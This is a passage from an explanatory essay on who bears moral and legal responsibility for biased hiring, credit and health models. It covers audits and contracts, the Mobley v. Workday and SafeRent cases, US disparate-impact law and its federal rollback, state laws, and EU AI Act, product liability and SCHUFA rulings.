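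*The Accountability Horizon* cites experiments by Noh in which laypeople distributed responsibility across the humans and the AI involved. The experiments do not show that laypeople are right to do so. Software cannot compensate anyone, suffer from a punishment or explain itself to a regulator out of a sense of duty. If the public assigns 30% of the responsibility to the software, the organisations behind it may have to answer for only 70% of the harm.

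### Assigning duties before something goes wrong

Thompson concludes that organisations should name overseers in advance. An overseer monitors how the organisation works and recommends changes, so that if a known weakness later causes harm, it is clear who should have dealt with it. Overseers need to be independent enough to object and close enough to the work to understand it. These aims conflict because people learn most about an organisation from colleagues they may then be reluctant to criticise.

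Investigations should also name who did what. Thompson criticises the US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 for conclusions such as "information was not shared", which do not identify who failed to share it. Readers of the commission's report could not tell which jobs to redesign. An incident report on a model has the same weakness if it records only that "subgroup testing was not performed".

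Three common arrangements can put such duties into practice. The evidence for them comes from individual cases, which show how the arrangements succeed or fail but not how much harm they prevent overall.

Internal audits can miss problems they aren't designed to find. pymetrics checked its hiring models for bias, but outside researchers found gaps in particular jobs. An audit can also find a fault without anyone correcting it, as happened with the British police's facial recognition software. Cooper and colleagues recommend auditing every stage instead of only the finished system, which would make it easier to link a harm to its source. The auditor also needs to report to someone who can stop the release.

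Sign-off achieves little if the people approving a system have not seen it tested. The committee that reviewed the St George's program missed a bias that a simple test would have exposed. An approval should therefore record which tests the approver saw, who objected, and what happened to each objection. Giving every reviewer the power to stop a release makes each reviewer's duty clear.

**Contract terms** can give a deployer or auditor access they would otherwise lack. The researchers could find the gaps at pymetrics because the company had agreed to share its data on independent terms. Access does not guarantee a timely result, since Upstart had already updated its lending model before the outside investigation ended. A contract should require the vendor to keep a copy of the version under review and give notice of any update. It should also allow the deployer to test the model on its own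 cases and share the results with an outside auditor.

A vendor that releases a model for anyone to download has no such contract with most of its users. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers consider how a system is released when they decide who should address its harms. A developer that gives up control over how its model is used has more reason to test it widely and publish its limits before release.

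*What's my role?* (2024), which concerns safety-critical AI, recommends setting out each participant's role responsibilities while a system is still in development. The table does this for an ordinary supervised learning project. An organisation that uses it should replace the job titles with people's names. For disputed cases, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* offers the sensible rule of dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

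| Stage | Decision | Who controls it | Who could have known of a fault | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Whom to include, and whether the data suit the new purpose | Collector and dataset maintainer; developer who reuses the data | Maintainer, from the source; developer, from counts by date, label and group | Datasheet, inclusion rule, number of cases before and after each change |
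| Labelling | Instructions, number of annotators, how to settle disagreements | Organisation that commissions the labels | That organisation, from a re-checked sample; annotators, from doubtful cases | Instructions, every annotator's label, error rates by group |
| Choice of target | Which recorded quantity stands in for the real goal | Developer; deployer, when deciding whether to buy | Both, by comparing the label with an independent measure | Labels considered, results with each, reasons for the choice |
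| Training | Features, loss function, compression, choice between candidates | Developer | Developer, from results by group for several candidates | Code, data version, saved model, results for rejected candidates |
| Testing | Test cases, groups to compare, lowest acceptable result | Developer; deployer for local tests; internal auditor | Developer and auditor, from the tests; deployer, from knowledge of its own population | Test data, results by group, list of untested groups, who received the report |
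| Purchase | Access to data, right to test, notice of updates | Vendor and the deployer's purchasing manager | Vendor, from known limits; deployer, from questions the vendor would not answer | Signed terms, vendor's answers, permission for outside audits |
| Release | Whether to approve, delay or reject the model | Named approver, and reviewers who can stop the release | Approver and reviewers, from the test report | Signed decision, evidence seen, objections and replies |
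| Use | Threshold, permitted uses, when staff may override a score | Deployer's managers; staff in individual cases | Managers, from decisions by group; staff, from scores that conflict with the facts of a case | Scores, final decisions, overrides with reasons, training records |
| Monitoring | When to retest, correct or withdraw the model, and how to help people it harmed | Named overseer at the deployer; vendor for corrections | Overseer, from complaints and later outcomes; vendor, from reports by other customers | Complaints, outcomes by group, dates of updates, corrections and compensation |

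## How the law divides responsibility

A court can hold an organisation liable for a biased model only if the law covers that organisation and that kind of harm, and the person harmed proves their case. Legal responsibility can therefore differ from moral responsibility. If a statute mentions only employers, a vendor that chose a bad label may not be liable, while an employer that knew nothing about the label may have to pay damages.

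### Disparate impact

US law distinguishes intentional discrimination, called disparate treatment, from disparate impact, which requires no intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma and certain test scores for jobs that people without them did well. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. In 1991 Congress wrote the principle into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination. A claim about race or sex has three steps:

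1. The applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a significant disparity.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs.

Suppose software recommends 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants for a warehouse job. The employer might argue in defence that the scores predict supervisors' ratings, but this helps only if the ratings reflect how well people do the job. Even if the defence succeeds, the applicants could look for a model that predicts performance equally well with a smaller gap between the groups, as investigators did with Upstart's lending model.

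Age claims are harder to win, because an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday rather than the employers he applied to. By his account, he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and has been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

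The federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company can become an agent when employers delegate to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether the agent uses a person or a program. Lin rejected Workday's argument that discrimination law does not cover the company because it only sells software.

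Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

She also tested Workday's position on a hypothetical case. A vendor knows that its tool rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers using it do not. Because the employers have no discriminatory intent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination if the law did not cover the vendor.

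Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because agencies find candidates and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a tool has discriminatory effects is not the same as intending them. She let the disparate impact claims proceed because of the number and timing of the rejections and the allegation that Workday trained its software on biased data. A court has to accept a plaintiff's factual allegations at this stage, so the ruling is not evidence that the software discriminates.

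In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join his age claim. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 could join if they met three conditions:

1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application.
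2. The result was not a recommendation to hire them.
3. The employer received that result, or the software rejected them automatically.

The group excludes anyone the software filtered out using only criteria the employer chose, as in the spreadsheet example. Workday objected that employers can switch the AI features off or ignore them. Lin replied that all the members share the question of whether the system disadvantages older people, however much weight each employer gave the results. One feature rates how well an applicant's skills match a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and Lin left the parties to settle later which ratings count as a recommendation.

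Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim.

### Who holds the evidence

To show a disparity, the plaintiffs need to know who applied, how the software scored them and what happened next. Workday stores these records, but under its standard contract each customer "owns all right, title and interest" to its content, as quoted by the employment law firm CDF Labor Law (2026). In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the company had no right to obtain the data on demand. Some third parties had responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday instead, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

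A year earlier, Lin had thought Workday could probably use applicant records to identify people to notify, because its contracts allow access under a court order. Beeler held that this exception did not give Workday control of the data for the purpose of producing evidence.

Beeler also ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not sent the results to a regulator. Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but Beeler did not think this waived the privilege. She did order Workday to produce its government filings on its workforce, because the company uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

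Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that advises employers and vendors, reports in *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* that Lin upheld Beeler's reasoning in June 2026. The firm recommends that clients who want their tests to be privileged have lawyers choose the data and methods from the start. It also warns that a company risks losing the privilege if it cites favourable tests in its defence.

The case shows how four kinds of control can belong to different parties:

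| What | Who controls it | Consequence for the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Workday | Applicants can challenge one system instead of suing each employer |
| Settings | Each employer, which enables and configures the features | Workday argues that a court would have to examine each job separately |
| Applicant data | Each employer, though Workday stores it | Applicants may have to obtain it from many employers |
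| Bias test results | Workday and its lawyers | Applicants cannot see them |

In June 2026 Judge Lin also allowed claims under California law, which covers race, sex and age. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin let one plaintiff pursue a federal disability claim based on proxies from which software might infer illness, such as medical leave.

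Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group of applicants suing over age, and not to let the plaintiffs represent much larger classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the group, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include it. The missing analysis may reflect who holds the records as much as the strength of the claim.

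Workday also points out that people reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence for either side, because employers rejected most of the people who join such a lawsuit.

The hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and Workday denies liability. The age claim is also legally vulnerable because two federal appeals courts in other regions have held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate impact claims about age. Lin disagreed, but a higher court could overrule her.

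### A tenant-screening vendor that settled

SafeRent Solutions, which sells landlords a score for rental applicants, also argued that its customers made the decisions. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a good record of paying rent and held a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covers much of a tenant's rent. A landlord still turned her down after SafeRent recommended against accepting her. She and other applicants sued, arguing that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people because it relied on credit history but ignored vouchers.

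If that description is right, the model lacked an important feature. A voucher makes missed rent less likely, so a model that ignores vouchers would overstate the risk for people who have one. In July 2023 a federal court allowed the housing discrimination claim against SafeRent to continue. In November 2024 the court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. SafeRent also agreed to restrict its scoring of applicants with vouchers for five years, unless an independent organisation validated the score.

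The SafeRent case shows that a vendor can face serious costs over a decision that a landlord formally makes, although SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing and a settlement sets no precedent.

### The federal retreat and the states

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate this liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace complaints, told staff to close cases that rested only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations receiving federal money. The consumer finance regulator proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules in November 2025,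 and the housing department proposed a similar change for housing in January 2026.

The EEOC supported Mobley when Workday tried to have his case dismissed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the agency cited its own guidance on AI and adverse impact, which it later deleted.

The executive order argues that disparate impact pressures employers to consider race to balance their numbers. An employer that fears a lawsuit may indeed adjust its hiring to avoid a gap without asking whether the gap is justified. But the second step of the legal test allows a justified practice to continue. Without disparate impact, it would also be hard to hold anyone liable for a model that learned a bias nobody intended.

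An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue under Title VII without the EEOC's support. But they lose the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins, which matters a great deal when the vendor and the employers hold all the evidence.

State law has become more important as a result. These rules were in force in December 2026:

| State | In force since | Main effect | Whom it binds |
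|---|---|---|---|
| California | October 2025 | A company that screens applicants for an employer can count as its agent, including when it uses software; automated decision records must last four years | Employers and vendors that act as agents |
| New Jersey | December 2025 | Detailed rules on disparate impact, including from automated hiring tools | Employers, landlords, lenders and others |
| Illinois | January 2026 | No AI that has a discriminatory effect, and no use of postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group; notice to applicants and staff | Employers |
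| Connecticut | October 2026 | Employers cannot use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim | Employers |

Mills (2026) describes Connecticut's law in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. These laws go further than New York City's audit law, which is mainly about disclosure.

California's regulations also make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defence. A vendor there may have to choose between keeping its tests private and relying on them in court. It could run two sets of tests, one for its lawyers and one it is willing to publish, but applicants would then see only the published set.

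State AI laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, directing the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge them in court. The order does not itself cancel any of these laws.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) assigns duties before anyone suffers harm. The strictest apply to high-risk systems, which include most software for selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness or deciding who can receive essential public benefits. The Act divides these duties between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer.

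| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check the training and test data for faults and biases | Ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Testing | Measure accuracy and manage risks before sale | Follow the instructions for use |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign competent, trained staff |
| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
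| After sale | Monitor performance and correct faults | Watch for risks, report them, and suspend use if necessary |
| People affected | Give deployers the information they need | Tell people about the system and, on request, explain its role in certain decisions |

Article 10 of the Act covers many of the faults that enter through data. Providers must document where the data came from, how they prepared and labelled them, and what they assume the data measure. They must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Under such a rule, a vendor that used medical cost to measure need would have to document that assumption, and an auditor could then question it.

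A deployer takes over the provider's duties if it does any of three things:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial change that the provider did not plan for when it assessed the system.
- It uses a system for a new purpose that makes it high-risk, for example by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

An employer that changes a cutoff within the range the provider planned for would normally remain a deployer. One that retrains the model on its own past hiring decisions could become the provider, because it has chosen new labels. It is sensible to assign responsibility according to control, but a small employer may not realise that a technical change has made it responsible for the whole system.

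The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. That could give a vendor a reason to delay a redesign, even one that would reduce bias.

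Regulators can fine organisations that break these rules, but the Act does not itself provide compensation. A rejected applicant has to find that elsewhere.

### Compensation in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

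The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. If the clinic's follow-up model misses an infection and the patient loses a leg, the patient may have a claim against the vendor. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of the same kind of labelling fault has no claim under this directive.

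A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped more of these people. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, which could have included discrimination claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that an organisation's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

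EU data protection law generally restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In Germany, a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave only general information and withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

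In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank would have been unable to explain the score, because it did not know the method, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it, because it had made no decision. Lin closed a similar gap for hiring software by looking at whether an employer had delegated part of its job, rather than at how heavily it relied on the result, as the EU court did with the bank.

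The SCHUFA ruling requires the agency to have a legal basis for the automated decision and, where the law allows such a decision, to provide safeguards such as human review. It does not make a score unlawful merely because it is wrong or biased. How strongly a bank must rely on a score for the ruling to apply is a question of fact, and the applicant may have no way of knowing what else the bank considered.

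### One fault under each set of rules

In this hypothetical case, a vendor trains hiring software to predict whether employees were promoted within three years, using promotion as a proxy for ability. Managers in the training data often passed over good workers aged 40 or older, so the promotion label understates older people's ability. The vendor recommends a cutoff score of 50, but an employer with many applicants chooses 70. The table shows how many equally qualified applicants pass.

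| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion label, cutoff of 50 | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |
| Promotion label, cutoff of 70 | 30% | 18% | 0.60 |
| Accurate label, cutoff of 70 | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |

The label creates the gap, and the higher cutoff doubles it from 6 percentage points to 12. If 500 qualified people aged 40 or over apply, 90 pass, instead of the 150 who would have passed with an accurate label, so 60 people lose an interview. The vendor can truthfully say that its recommended cutoff kept the ratio above 0.8, and the employer that it knew nothing about the label.

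| Law | Vendor, which chose the label | Employer, which chose the cutoff | What the 60 people could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal age discrimination law | Possibly liable as an agent, on Lin's reading | Possibly liable, unless it relied on a reasonable factor other than age | Lost pay or a change in the practice |
| California discrimination law | Possibly liable for its own part in screening | Possibly liable | Damages or a change in the practice |
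| EU equality law | Depends on national law | Liable for indirect discrimination unless it can justify the practice | Compensation under national law |
| EU AI Act, once the duties apply | Must check the data and document what the label measures | Must follow instructions and monitor the system | An explanation from the employer, but no compensation |
| EU data protection law | May be responsible if the employer draws strongly on the score | Responsible for its own automated decisions | Information, human review, and compensation for damage from a breach |
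| EU product liability | Not liable for a lost interview | Not liable for a lost interview | Nothing |

The employer's ignorance is a poor defence to a disparate impact claim, which does not depend on intent. Ignorance could matter more in an ordinary negligence claim, where a court considers what a careful employer would have checked. The entry on data protection applies SCHUFA to a hiring score. That case was about credit, but its reasoning fits hiring too.

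EU law would give an injured patient an easier claim against a vendor than a rejected applicant has, even if both vendors made the same labelling mistake. If that mistake were in a triage model and led to a patient's injury, the vendor could be liable under the new EU directive without proof of carelessness. The hospital would normally be liable only under national law, often on proof of fault.

### Vendor, deployer or both

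The best argument for vendor liability is that the vendor can often fix a fault once for everyone. Suppose 100 employers use the invented software. Replacing the label would cost the vendor $100,000, while investigating it would cost the employers $5,000 each, or $500,000 in total. Many employers would also have too few applicants to detect the gap, whereas the manufacturer of the health software could check its cost label on national data.

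If only the vendor were liable, the employer would have little reason to examine its cutoff. The vendor could also have to pay for a use it had warned against. It might respond by refusing to let customers change any settings, including those that would make the system fairer for their applicants.

The employer that deploys hiring software decides whether to use it, knows the job, and sees who gets hired. It is also the party an applicant can identify. Making it liable gives it a reason to demand tests and audit rights before signing a contract. This works for a large company with bargaining power, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Suing employers one at a time can also hide a fault they share, because each can present its own hiring disparity as an accident.

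Holding both the vendor and the employer liable matches how they divide control. The vendor would be responsible for the label and the employer for the cutoff, and applicants could sue either without first working out which choice kept them from getting an interview. In the invented case, a court could reasonably assign half of the 12-point gap to the employer's cutoff, since the gap was 6 points at the recommended cutoff, though real cases will seldom provide such clear figures.

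Shared liability costs more to litigate and gives each defendant a reason to blame the other. Contracts can also shift the cost to whichever party has less bargaining power. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1981 that an employer found liable under Title VII has no federal right to make another party pay a share. An employer that wants its vendor to pay part of the cost therefore needs to negotiate this in advance.

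Even so, holding both the vendor and the employer liable is the better rule for systems like Workday's, provided each is responsible for choices it could have checked. Rules on evidence are also needed, because applicants gain little from a right to sue two organisations if one holds the data, the other holds the tests, and neither has to produce them. Courts could presume a disparity when a party withholds data it controls, much as they can presume a defect under the new EU directive. That might discourage some companies from testing unless the presumption also applied to companies that had never tested.
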